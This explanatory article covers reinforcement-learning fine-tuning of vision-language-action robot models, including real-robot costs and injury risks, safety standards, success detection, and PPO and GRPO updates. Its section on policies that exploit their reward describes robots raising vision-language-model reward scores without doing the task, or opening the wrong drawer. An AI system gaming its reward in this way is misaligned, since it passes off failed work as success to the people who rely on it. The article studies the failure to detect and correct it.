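# Fine-tuning vision-language-action robot models with reinforcement learning when real-world trials are costly and risky

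## What vision-language-action models are and why they need more than demonstrations

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large neural network that controls a robot. It takes in camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink", and it outputs movements for the robot's arms and grippers. Engineers start with a vision-language model, which has already learned to connect pictures with words from web data, and train it further on recordings of people operating robots. The resulting model can copy a wide range of skills, but it also drops things and misses sockets, and adding more recordings reduces these errors only slowly. In reinforcement learning (RL), the robot instead attempts a task many times, and training strengthens whatever led to success. This practice is slow on a real robot and can break things or hurt people. The robot can practise in simulation instead,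 but the simulated world differs from the real one.

The name VLA dates from RT-2, which Google announced in July 2023. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) explains that Google already had a model that wrote English commands for a second, smaller network to carry out. The RT-2 team removed the smaller network and trained the large one to output the movements itself. In one test, the robot moved a Coke can to a photograph of Taylor Swift, although she was not in the robot recordings. The model had learned to recognize her from web data and to move objects from robot data, and the whole reason for starting with a vision-language model is to combine the two.

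### From images to movement

*Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026), a paper on a VLA from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, lists the usual inputs: images, a language instruction and the robot's proprioceptive state, which is roughly the current positions of its joints and grippers. The model outputs an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions that the robot carries out before the network processes new images. A model from the US company Physical Intelligence takes about 100 milliseconds to predict the next 50 steps, according to The Robot Report, drawing on the research firm Sacra. Chunks let the robot avoid running a very large network at every step, but if a cup slips early in a chunk, the robot can't correct for it until the next one. Roboticists call a rule for choosing the next action from the current observation a policy, and a VLA is one kind of policy.

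RT-2 produced robot movements as text. Given an image and a question about what the robot should do next, it output a string like "1 128 91 241 5 101 127 217". Three of these numbers set the gripper's position, three its rotation, and the last how far it opened. The arm moved a few inches, the camera took a new picture, and the cycle repeated, often dozens of times per task. OpenVLA, an open-weight model from 2024, follows the same scheme. It divides the range of each movement into 256 levels and outputs the level's number as a token, the unit in which language models read and write. This suits a language model, which already works by picking the next token from a fixed list. But rounding loses precision, and the model generates tokens one at a time, so a chunk of 50 steps with seven numbers each would take 350 passes through the network.

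Physical Intelligence's π0 and π0.5 avoid this by using flow matching, which produces the whole chunk together by gradually turning random noise into actions. A smaller "action expert" generates the actions, using what the vision-language model has extracted from the images and the instruction. In π0.7, the company's April 2026 model, the language model has four billion parameters and the action expert has 860 million, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*.

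*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), on Xiaomi's newer model, spells out the mathematics. Training takes a recorded chunk $a$ and a random chunk $\epsilon$ and blends them:

$$\tilde{a}^{\tau} = \tau a + (1-\tau)\,\epsilon$$

Here $\tau$ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the recorded actions). The network receives the blend and learns to predict the direction from the noise to the recorded actions, which for a straight path is $a - \epsilon$. To act, the robot's computer draws fresh noise and follows the predicted direction in five steps of 0.2. For example, if the noise for one number in the chunk is −0.6 and the right value is 0.4, the direction is 1.0, and five steps of 0.2 bring the number to 0.4.

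Starting from random noise lets a flow-matching policy produce different actions in the same situation. If half the demonstrators went left around an obstacle and half went right, a network trained to output one best guess could average the two routes and hit the obstacle. A flow-matching policy can take either route, depending on the noise. Unlike a token model, however, it does not directly give the probability of each action it outputs, which is a drawback for RL.

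### Two stages of training

Both kinds of model usually go through two stages. The first is broad pretraining on recordings of many tasks, often from many robots. The second is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), further training to copy demonstrations of the task that the robot will actually do. The aim in both stages is imitation, which *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* writes as

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H} \mid o_t, l)\right]$$

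Training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ so that the policy $\pi_\theta$, given the observation $o_t$ and the instruction $l$, makes the recorded chunk of $H$ actions as probable as possible, on average over all the recordings.

Robots have no archive comparable to the internet, which language models learned from, so people have to record demonstrations, usually by steering the robot remotely through the task (teleoperation). Lee reports that workers recorded more than 130,000 demonstrations for RT-2 with 13 robots over 17 months, which is about 20 per robot per day.

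Xiaomi got around the bottleneck by collecting most of its data without robots. Its pretraining set holds over 100,000 hours of real-world manipulation, which people recorded using handheld grippers fitted with sensors. A vision-language model captioned the recordings in about two weeks. In a second stage, Xiaomi used about 7,200 hours of its own robot data to adapt the model to real arms and ordinary instructions.

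SFT for a new task then needs far less data. Xiaomi (2026) reports that, with an average of under 10 hours of demonstrations per task, its model reached 75% success across four tasks such as packing a phone and refilling a printer, against 40% for π0.5. Raising the average to just under 40 hours brought Xiaomi's model to 85% and π0.5 to 53%, so roughly four times the human labour added ten to thirteen points. On printer refilling, Xiaomi's model dropped from 70% to 60% with the extra data. This may be noise, since every per-task score is a multiple of ten and the number of trials was probably small.

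### Where robot models stand in late 2026

Reported success rates range from about 13% to 95%, depending on the model and at least as much on who chose the tasks. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026), a post on NVIDIA's blog, reports that GR00T 2 averaged 71% across 50 tasks after one demonstration per task and 95% after five. (GR00T 2 is a "world action model", a close relative of the VLA that also predicts how its actions will change the scene.) *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from a group of universities with 18 deliberately hard tasks on real two-armed robots. Ten policies were tested with ten trials per task, and the best, π0.5, succeeded in 12.8% of trials. Human experts steering the same robots succeeded in every trial, so the hardware was capable of the tasks. The leaderboard dates from July, before GR00T 2 came out.

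The robot maker Figure tested its Helix 2.5 model in 30 unfamiliar homes, where it had to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. It completed 56% of trials, against 9% for a version without pretraining on human behaviour, as Salvador (2026) reports in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. The homes and objects were new to the model, but Figure had trained it on demonstrations of the same three chores in other places, according to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*. A trial counted as a failure if a human intervened even once for safety.

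General-purpose language models have overtaken dedicated robot models on some rankings. In the index behind Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), they hold the first two places. They typically control a robot by writing code. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, describes GPT-6 Astra using a cheap robot arm to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge, and doing it very well by the fifth iteration. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 41.2% of trials over 16 two-armed tasks in a test by the robotics company XDOF, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier.

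They are slow, however. On the hardest real-robot tasks in Playground's analysis, the leading model finishes one in ten, taking about 30 minutes and $115 of computing per completed task. Playground projects nine in ten within a year, at about three minutes each, if the pace of progress since September holds. It may well not hold, but three months of very fast progress make the projection hard to dismiss. For now, a VLA is still the better choice for work that needs a new decision several times a second.

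### How small mistakes add up

A policy that has copied thousands of good demonstrations still fails often, partly because small errors add up over a long task. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and the policy has a 99% chance of getting each one right. If one mistake ruins the attempt and the steps are independent, the chance of finishing is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. To finish nine times in ten, the policy would need about 99.9% per step.

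In practice, mistakes are not independent, because one makes the next more likely. Skilled operators seldom blunder, so their recordings mostly show tasks going well. Suppose the gripper closes a centimetre too far left and tips over a cup. If no recording contains a tipped cup, the network has no example to copy, and its next action is a kind of guess. A bad guess takes the scene even further from the recordings. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analysed the worst case in 2010. If a policy errs with probability $\epsilon$ per step in familiar situations, one early slip can spoil every step after it, so the total error over $T$ steps can grow as $\epsilon T^2$, and doubling the length of a task can quadruple it.

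Robots can recover from some mistakes. Physical Intelligence says that π0.5 does not always succeed on its first try in a new home but is often somewhat flexible in trying again. So 37% is an illustration, not a forecast. Still, the RoboDojo results look much as one would expect if errors accumulate. The benchmark gives points for partial progress, and π0.5 scored 28 out of 100 at filling a pen holder without finishing once in ten trials. In the benchmark's simulated half, π0.5's average score on one group of tasks fell from 20.9 to 5.8 when Chen and colleagues made the scenes less familiar by varying the background, lighting and clutter.

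One response is to demonstrate the missing situations. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes this as the common pattern among its customers, who collect demonstrations, train, test on the robot, and use the failures to choose what to record next. This works, but every round takes hours of human work, and some faults lie in the imitation objective itself. That objective penalises distance from the recording regardless of the consequences, so a two-millimetre error can count the same in open air as at the mouth of a socket. Plain imitation also doesn't learn from the robot's own failed attempts, and it doesn't reward the policy for working faster than the person it copies.

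### Learning from trial and error

RL trains on outcomes instead. Take one of the RoboDojo tasks, inserting a charger, at which π0.5 failed ten times out of ten. One attempt, from start to success, failure or time-out, is a rollout. At each step $t$ the policy receives a reward $r_t$, a number that expresses what the engineers want. Often it is simply 1 when the plug is in and 0 at every other moment. The return is the sum of the rewards over the rollout, and RL looks for the parameters that make the average return as large as possible:

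$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

The average is over rollouts of the policy $\pi_\theta$. The discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a success at step 50 is worth 0.61 and a success at step 100 is worth 0.37, so succeeding sooner gives a higher return.

To improve the policy, the algorithm has to estimate which actions helped. It uses the advantage, which is how much better an action or a rollout turned out than the policy's average from that situation. Ignoring discounting, if the policy plugs in the charger in three attempts out of ten, the average return is 0.3, so a successful rollout has an advantage of +0.7 and a failed one −0.3. Training makes the actions in the successful rollout more probable and those in the failed one less probable. Many methods also train a critic,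 a second network that estimates the future reward of taking an action in a given situation, so that training can still reinforce a good action within a failed attempt.

The same calculation shows why RL doesn't replace demonstrations. If all ten attempts fail, every return equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the policy gets no learning signal. SFT first has to train the policy until it succeeds occasionally.

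On-policy RL learns only from rollouts of the current policy and discards them after each update. Off-policy RL can also reuse older data from any source, including human demonstrations, so it needs less robot time.

There is decent evidence that practice adds to what robots learn from demonstrations. Physical Intelligence had used RL to train separate specialist models for folding laundry, making espresso and building boxes. The company's *π0.7* (2026) reports that one general model matches the specialists' success rates, sometimes at higher speed, without fine-tuning for each task. The general model's training data included experience that the specialists had generated during RL, so it still relied on their practice.

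RL can take place on real robots or in simulation, and both have drawbacks. Even a well-organised laboratory like XDOF's can run only 480 real trials a day, using six robot stations in parallel to test a finished model. A policy that is still exploring will also try movements that no demonstrator would, which could damage the robot or injure anyone nearby. In NVIDIA's simulator, thousands of robots can practise at once, and a broken one costs nothing. But Chen and colleagues point out that simulators do not fully capture contact between objects, motor errors or camera noise. Inserting a plug into a socket involves all three. RL strengthens whatever earns reward in the simulator, including movements that succeed only because the simulator is wrong.

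## What trial and error costs and risks on a physical robot

A robot that practises in the real world has no simulator errors to exploit, but it has to practise in real time. A training run of three million control steps would be unremarkable in a simulator. At 10 steps per second, a physical robot would need about 83 hours of continuous motion to complete it, or about two working weeks, not counting the time needed to put objects back in place and replace parts.

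A faster controller shortens the time each step takes, but long tasks still limit the number of attempts. Su, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Pretraining to Proficiency*, ran their robots at 30 steps per second, a rate at which three million steps would take 28 hours. Their tasks last 20 to 120 seconds, or 600 to 3,600 steps, so three million steps allow roughly 800 to 5,000 attempts. If the reward is only success or failure, the policy gets one piece of feedback from each attempt.

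Simulated experiments can easily use that many. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained policies to open a drawer in simulation, and each training run took 40 rounds of 126 rollouts, or 5,040 in all. In *Find Something You Can't Do*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) completed 456 rollouts on a real arm in six hours, or about 47 seconds each. At that pace, one drawer run would take 66 hours. Luo and colleagues did eight runs with each of two rewards to be sure that the difference between them was not due to chance. All sixteen runs would have kept one real arm running continuously for six weeks.

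After most attempts, somebody has to put the objects back, and a person or program has to decide whether the attempt succeeded. If a reset takes 30 seconds, 5,040 resets add 42 hours to the time the robot spends moving. An operator usually has to watch the arm so they can stop it if necessary. Motors, cables and gripper pads wear out, and objects chip, bend or fall on the floor. Testing takes more time still. At every checkpoint, Fang and colleagues had people judge 800 rollouts (20 of each of eight tasks, for each of five training runs), which would take over ten hours at the pace above.

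### Damage and injury

A robot arm can damage itself without touching anything. *Don't Run with Scissors* (2025), a paper on VLAs shrunk by removing parts of the network, labels a rollout unsafe if the policy drives a joint close to or past its mechanical limit, because this wears out the actuators. It applies the same label if the arm collides with its surroundings or moves outside the working zone. A policy can also crush or spill what the arm is holding, or knock over nearby objects.

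Robots endanger people mainly when they are within reach, and during training people may enter that space to reset the scene or free a jammed object. *Robotics*, a hazard page from the US workplace safety agency OSHA, cites a 1984 report on a worker who entered a robot's working range to do maintenance and was pinned between the robot and a steel safety pole. In *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, Sanders, Sener and Chen (2024) found 77 robot accidents in OSHA's severe injury reports for 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 of these accidents, which resulted in 66 injuries, mostly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23, which mostly resulted in leg and foot fractures.

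Industrial robots in those years mostly repeated fixed programs, so we can't use these figures to estimate how often a learning robot would hurt someone. Still, RL may add risk because it deliberately produces unpredicted movements and unpredicted program changes. The trade magazine Occupational Health & Safety (2018), summarising OSHA's technical manual, lists both among the causes of collisions.

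### How RL adds to the danger

A policy can't discover better actions without trying ones it would not normally take, usually by adding random noise. Unbounded noise on every joint of an arm could send it into the table. Su and colleagues add noise within tight bounds. When their robot practises grasping a small brick, learning can change only how far the gripper opens, and the original VLA controls everything else.

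The robot's policy also changes while people are working next to it. An operator who has watched a robot unplug a cable fifty times can't assume that it will do the same after the next update. Su and colleagues tested EXPO-FT, a method that keeps updating the whole VLA during practice. On a task of unplugging a cable and plugging it in elsewhere, success fell from 10 trials in 20 to 4 in 20, and the robot became worse at unplugging, which it had previously done reliably. This was a harsh test, because the published version of EXPO-FT relies on human interventions, which Su and colleagues left out.

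Training a policy to maximise a critic's estimates pushes it towards actions that the critic overrates, which tend to be the ones missing from the critic's data. Suppose five untried movements are all worth 0.3, but the critic estimates their values as 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6. Training pushes the policy towards the movement rated 0.6, which is the critic's largest error. The robot then has to carry out that movement for the critic to learn that it is worse than estimated.

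Action chunks delay any correction. At 30 steps per second, a 50-step chunk lasts 1.7 seconds, and at a gentle 25 centimetres per second the gripper can travel about 40 centimetres in that time. Many systems carry out only the first part of each chunk for this reason, but even a short part lasts much longer than an impact.

Most VLAs also have no sense of touch. On camera, a gripper resting on a table looks much the same as one pressing down hard. In Su and colleagues' earbud task, the gripper partly hides the slot in the charging case, and a properly seated earbud looks the same as one lying on top until the gripper lets go. Using a separate vision-language model to monitor the robot may not help much. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) found that contact between a robot and its surroundings was the main thing such models missed,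 and that depth information alone did not fix this. A human expert did far better overall but had the same weakness, which suggests that the images often don't show whether the robot is touching something.

### Collision and damage rates in tests

Most measured rates of unsafe behaviour come from simulators, where collisions do no physical damage. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) checked every rollout in existing VLA tests against a set of physical limits. A rollout is unsafe if, for example, contact force exceeds 200 newtons, a bystander object moves more than 5 millimetres, or the robot tilts a held object by more than 15 degrees while carrying it. Fifteen policies each succeeded in over 90% of their tabletop rollouts, but each broke a limit in 18% to 28% of its rollouts. In simulated kitchens, 38% to 56% of the *successful* rollouts broke a limit. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 had the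 highest success rate in the kitchens, at 82%, but was unsafe in half of its rollouts.

Some of these limits are strict, since nudging a jar by six millimetres rarely matters. On one kitchen task, moving an object from a drawer to a counter, every successful rollout of every policy broke a limit, so the limit may not suit the task. Simulated contact forces are also partly artefacts of the physics engine. There is a little evidence from real hardware. In a pilot on a small arm, Fan and colleagues judged 4 of 26 successful rollouts unsafe.

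For RL, the difference between failed and successful rollouts matters more than the absolute rates at which they break limits. Across 18,000 simulated rollouts, 58% of failures broke a limit, compared with 22% of successes. At these rates, a policy that succeeds 20% of the time would break a limit in about half its rollouts, and one that succeeds 90% of the time would do so in about a quarter. The real difference is probably smaller, because many of the failures come from the harder kitchen tasks. Still, training is likely to be most dangerous early on, when the policy fails most.

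The two tabletop policies trained with RL broke limits in 22% and 24% of rollouts, about as often as the policies trained only to imitate demonstrations, so there is no sign that rewarding success made them gentler. Fan and colleagues also found that force-limit violations typically lasted one control step in the tabletop tests and four in the kitchens, at most 200 milliseconds. A policy that takes new observations only at the end of each action chunk would often miss the whole violation.

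Obstacles make failure much more likely. In *VLA-Stem*, Zou, Yu and colleagues (2026) placed obstacles in three simulated tasks, often close to the target. With a fixed obstacle, π0's success rate at picking up a cube fell from 69% to 1%, and it collided in 94% of trials. π0.5's success rate fell from 72% to 3%, and it collided in 88%. Across all three tasks, with fixed and moving obstacles, the two models' collision rates ranged from 54% to 97%. The obstacles were deliberately awkward, so these results are closer to a worst case than to ordinary lab conditions, although a person reaching in to reset the scene is also a moving obstacle.

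### What the safety standards require

The main international standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, revised in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot by itself, as partly completed machinery. Part 2 covers the "application", which is the robot together with its gripper, the workpieces, the surrounding equipment and the task program. BSI's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the British edition of Part 2, no longer uses the term "collaborative robot", on the grounds that only an application can be validated as safe around people. In Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*, Roberta Nelson Shea of the robot maker Universal Robots explained the reason by asking whether a weak and gentle robot would be acceptable if its job was to handle a knife.

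Part 2 requires a risk assessment and then measures to reduce the risks, such as guards, emergency stops and monitored speed limits. If people share the space, the robot can slow down or stop as they approach, or engineers can limit its force so that contact does no harm. Part 1, which covers the robot itself, has become more explicit about safety functions, the parts of the control system that must keep working for the robot to be safe. According to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*, the 2011 edition of Part 1 required only a few safety functions and the 2025 edition requires more than 20.

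The limits on contact come from a 2016 specification, ISO/TS 15066, most of which is now part of ISO 10218-2. Germany's statutory accident insurers print the values in DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017). A robot that clamps a hand or presses on a chest may apply up to 140 newtons, or 65 on a face. The limits double for a brief knock, but the table gives no values for knocks to the face, forehead or skull, and designers are supposed to rule out contact with the head as far as they can. Pressure has separate limits because a sharp edge hurts at a much lower force. The pressure limits come from experiments on the pain thresholds of 100 people. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 gives the contact limits in an "informative" annex, as guidance. The 200-newton ceiling in Fan and colleagues' tests is within the limit for a brief knock to the hand, but it exceeds the limit for clamping a hand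 and is about three times the limit for clamping a face.

These precautions work best when engineers know how the robot will move. DGUV advises them to plan paths that stay away from people's heads, measure force and pressure at a few likely points of contact, and measure again after a program change. An RL run can update its policy many times an hour, and if each update counts as a program change, engineers could not repeat the measurements fast enough.

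Under the same guidance, testers measuring contact forces may count only the limits that a designated safety function enforces, and have to assume the worst possible speed, force and range for everything else. A laboratory can therefore treat the policy as completely unpredictable and rely on a separate controller that caps speed, force and workspace whatever the network outputs. The robot then has to move slowly and handle only light, blunt objects. A fence avoids the contact limits, but somebody has to stop the robot and go in for every manual reset.

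The standard covers workplaces where public access is restricted or prohibited, and it excludes service robots and household products. Trials in rented houses, like Figure's, would therefore fall outside its scope.

### Judging whether an attempt succeeded

A simulator can compute the reward directly because it already tracks where every object is. On a real robot, a person or a detector has to determine whether each attempt succeeded. Su and colleagues' rule-based detector for grasping toy bricks requires the brick to rise at least five centimetres and stay in the gripper for at least a second, with fresh images from the wrist camera to confirm it. This works because a lifted brick is easy to recognise. For the earbuds, a person still had to check the detector's results.

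A more general approach, used by Fang and colleagues, is to give a vision-language model the instruction and photographs from before and after the attempt, and ask whether the robot succeeded. They compared five models' answers with human labels on 100 pairs of photographs, and accuracy ranged from 95% to 100%. GPT-5.6 Terra made no mistakes and took 2.6 seconds per answer, but a perfect score on 100 pairs is still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%.

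Even 95% can be worse than it sounds. If the policy succeeds with probability $p$, and the detector is wrong with probability $e$ on successes and failures alike, then the share of rewards that are false is

$$\frac{(1-p)\,e}{(1-p)\,e + p\,(1-e)}$$

When a policy rarely succeeds, even a success detector that is right 95% of the time gives many false rewards. If the policy succeeds in 5% of 1,000 rollouts, the detector rewards, on average, 47.5 of the 50 successes and 47.5 of the 950 failures, so half of the rewards are false. If the policy succeeds in 40% of them, the detector rewards 380 of the 400 successes and 30 of the 600 failures, so only about 7% of the rewards are false. This is another reason to train the policy on demonstrations before starting RL, so that it already succeeds fairly often.

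Random detector errors mean the policy needs more rollouts to learn, but training still pushes it in the right direction. With this detector, the average reward is $0.05 + 0.9p$, where $p$ is the true success rate, so the average reward still rises with the true success rate. Systematic errors are much more dangerous, because a policy can learn to produce situations that the detector wrongly counts as successes.

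Vision-language models make systematic errors when judging robot rollouts. *RoboReward* (2026) tested Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model trained on robotics data, as a judge of real rollouts. The model gave full marks to a robot that was still holding a toy monkey above the towel where it was supposed to place it, and two out of five to a robot that had opened a drawer correctly. Rewording the instruction can also produce contradictory scores for the same rollout, a problem studied in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026). An older technique bases the reward on how similar an image is to the text of the instruction. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *MARVL* that the image representations used for this grouped scenes by camera angle rather than by task, and that the reward often fell as the robot got closer to its goal.

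### Policies that exploit their reward

In the clearest cases, the reward rises but the robot never does the task. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a policy trained on nut assembly using only a vision-language model's rewards, which rose steadily while true success stayed at zero. *SOLE-R1* (2026) reports that general-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Gemini failed as judges mainly in this way, because RL found behaviour that looked like progress. The SOLE-R1 model, which was built to judge robot videos, more often failed in a safer way, by giving rewards too flat or noisy to learn from.

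This sort of failure is at least easy to spot by watching the robot. Luo and colleagues found one that is much harder to notice. They trained a policy in simulation to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using a learned reward model called Robometer that scored each rollout from eight video frames. Success rose by 10 percentage points, but the share of rollouts in which the robot opened the upper drawer rose by 11 points. When they trained the same policy on the simulator's own record of whether the task was complete, success rose by 14 points and wrong-drawer failures hardly changed.

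The policies were then tested on a real arm, with 120 trials for each. Success rose from 11% before RL to 18% after training with Robometer, but wrong-drawer failures also rose from 8% to 24%, which the success rate alone would not have shown.

Robometer scored a random success higher than a random failure 85% of the time. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, that figure fell to 54%, barely better than chance. The overall figure had made Robometer look accurate beforehand because most failures were attempts in which very little happened, and these are easy to score low.

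The mathematics explains why both outcomes grew. RL fine-tuning often includes a penalty for moving far from the starting policy $\pi_0$. With this penalty, the best achievable policy makes each rollout $x$ more or less likely according to its reward:

$$\pi^*(x) \propto \pi_0(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

Here $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the starting policy opens the right drawer in 10% of rollouts and the wrong one in another 10%, and both outcomes score 0.7. The remaining 80% of rollouts score 0.1. With $\beta = 0.5$, the rates for both drawers rise to about 23%. An outcome can become more common without outscoring success, as long as it outscores the rollouts it replaces, most of which are low-scoring failures.

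This gives a test that needs only rollouts from the starting policy. Luo and colleagues used it on a second task, stacking a red cube with a decoy cube nearby, to predict which of three arrangements Robometer would get wrong. Training raised the share of rollouts that stacked the decoy from 20% to 69% in that arrangement, but did not raise it in the other two. To fix the problem, they re-rendered each video with every object that the instruction doesn't mention back in its starting position, so that moving the wrong drawer earned no reward. On the real arm, a policy trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 11% of trials and succeeded in 18%. This fix is easy in a simulator, but using it for practice on a real robot would require editing the video or reconstructing the scene.

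### Automating resets and the choice of task

Resets are harder to automate than rewards. As Fang and colleagues point out, a robot that could restore any scene would already have most of the skills it is supposed to be learning. For example, picking up a mug that is lying on its side can be harder than hanging it on a hook.

FIND mostly avoids resets by choosing tasks that undo each other. The eight tasks form four pairs, such as opening and closing a drawer or hanging up a mug and taking it down. After each rollout, a vision-language model identifies which of the eight tasks are possible given the current state of the table. FIND then picks one of these at random, weighting each task by one minus its success rate over the last 20 attempts. If the robot closes the drawer 90% of the time and hangs the mug 40% of the time, the weights are 0.1 and 0.6, so FIND picks the mug six times as often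 when both are possible. A small minimum weight keeps mastered tasks in rotation in case the robot gets worse at them.

The policy is a frozen π0.5 with a small network that adds corrections to its actions. Over five training runs, average success on the eight tasks, as judged by people, rose from 55% to 71.9%. Success improved much less when Fang and colleagues removed the task weighting. In one six-hour run of 456 rollouts, nobody labelled any outcomes, but a person had to rearrange the scene 30 times. In 21 of these cases the robot had dropped an object in an awkward position, in seven it had wedged objects together, and in two it had pushed something out of reach.

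That is far fewer interruptions than 456 manual resets, but the robot still needed help every 12 minutes on average and never ran longer than 48 minutes without it, so someone has to stay in the room. The method also requires tasks that can be reversed, which rules out cutting, gluing and pouring, at least without a supply of fresh materials.

Su and colleagues reduce the work by having the robot practise only the part of a task that goes wrong. If a task has three stages that succeed 60%, 50% and 30% of the time, the whole task succeeds 9% of the time, and the robot reaches the third stage in only 30% of attempts. If it practises the third stage by itself, every attempt exercises that stage and 30% of them earn a reward. With the 95% detector from earlier, the share of rewards that are false also falls from 35% to 11%.

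In the PARTS method, a person watches the original policy fail, picks out the weak stages, and writes down where each one starts, what counts as success and which movements learning may change. Coding agents (Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra) turn these notes into three programs, one to switch on the learned corrections, one to judge the outcome and one to reset the scene. After a successful grasp, for instance, the reset program lowers the brick to the table and lets go. A person does the resets the robot can't manage, such as pulling a seated earbud out of its case.

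The gains were large for the amount of practice. With 17 minutes of rollouts, the share of bricks the robot sorted before the deadline rose from 54% to 82%. With 29 minutes, success on the cable task rose from 10 of 20 trials to 19 of 20. Success on the earbud task quadrupled from a low base. Su and colleagues also report a combined rise from 32% to 61% for bricks and earbuds, which seems to average the brick-sorting score with the earbud success rate. Three other RL methods, given the same rollout time, did worse on every task. As published, all three also need a person to reset the scene, and two need a person to label outcomes.

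These minutes include only the robot's RL rollouts, not resets, pauses while the networks trained, the initial demonstrations, or the hours people spent choosing stages and checking the programs. Quick resets also restarted the earbud insertion from nearly the same position each time, so the corrections could become too specific to that position and fail in a full run, where the case sits at a slightly different angle. Su and colleagues addressed this by periodically training fresh networks on all the successes so far and a sample of the failures. Success on the earbud task was lower without this step.

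## How reinforcement learning updates a VLA in a simulator

A simulator can reset instantly and detect automatically whether each attempt succeeded, so RL can use far more attempts than any real arm could make.

### One round of training

*SimpleVLA-RL* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes a fairly simple version. The policy is a variant of OpenVLA that outputs chunks of action tokens. Each round of training starts from 64 scenes with the objects in slightly different positions, and the simulator runs eight copies of each scene, for a total of 512 rollouts. In every copy, the simulator renders a camera image, the policy outputs a chunk of actions, and the physics engine computes the result. This repeats until the robot succeeds or runs out of time.

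The policy picks each action token at random, using the probabilities the network assigns, because eight copies of a scene would be useless if the robot did the same thing in all of them. Li and colleagues make these probabilities more even by raising a setting called the temperature from 1 to 1.6. If the network gives one movement a probability of 90% and another 10%, a temperature of 1.6 changes these to about 80% and 20%. The robot then tries the less likely movement about twice as often, and probably fails more often too. In tests, the policy always picks the most probable token.

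When a rollout ends, the simulator gives it a reward of 1 if the task is complete and 0 if not. Every action in the rollout shares this reward, including clumsy actions in a successful rollout. The training program turns the rewards into advantages, uses the advantages to update the policy, and starts the next round.

At this rate, 300 rounds take more than 150,000 rollouts, which would take the real arm in Fang and colleagues' experiment twelve weeks. Li and colleagues' longest runs took one to two days on eight data-centre GPUs.

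### The clipped update

The rollouts show how well the old policy's actions worked. If one update changes the policy too much, they are no longer a good guide to what the new policy will do. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm from 2017, limits the change by maximising

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)\right], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

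Here $s_t$ is what the policy observes at step $t$, including the instruction, $a_t$ is the action it takes, and $\hat{A}_t$ is the estimated advantage of that action. The ratio $\rho_t$ is the action's probability under the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, divided by its probability under the policy that collected the rollouts, $\pi_{\text{old}}$. It starts at 1. The clip function keeps the ratio between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, often 0.8 and 1.2, and $\mathbb{E}_t$ averages over the steps in the batch.

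Suppose the old policy took a certain good action 10% of the time. Raising this to 12% improves the objective, but going higher brings no further improvement in this round because the clipped term stays flat. For a bad action that also started at 10%, the objective stops improving once the probability falls to 8%. If an update instead raises the bad action to 15%, the unclipped term is smaller, so taking the minimum of the two terms lets training bring the probability back down.

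PPO estimates the advantage with a critic. This critic predicts the future reward from a situation, $V(s_t)$, before the policy has chosen an action. The change from one prediction to the next indicates whether things have got better or worse:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad \hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

The setting $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how much credit or blame an action gets for later events. Suppose the critic predicts 0.3 before a grasp and 0.6 after it, but the robot drops the object 20 steps later and the prediction falls to zero. With $\lambda = 0.95$ and no discounting, the grasp gets +0.3 for raising the prediction and $0.95^{20} \times (-0.6) \approx -0.22$ for the drop. Its advantage is +0.08, so training slightly reinforces the grasp even though the attempt failed.

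### GRPO and a worked example

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which became popular for training language models to reason, doesn't need a critic. It runs a group of $G$ rollouts from the same starting scene and compares each one with the group's average. In Li and colleagues' version, the objective is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|\tau_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|\tau_i|}\min\left(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\, 1-\epsilon_L,\, 1+\epsilon_H)\,\hat{A}_i\right)\right]$$

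$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

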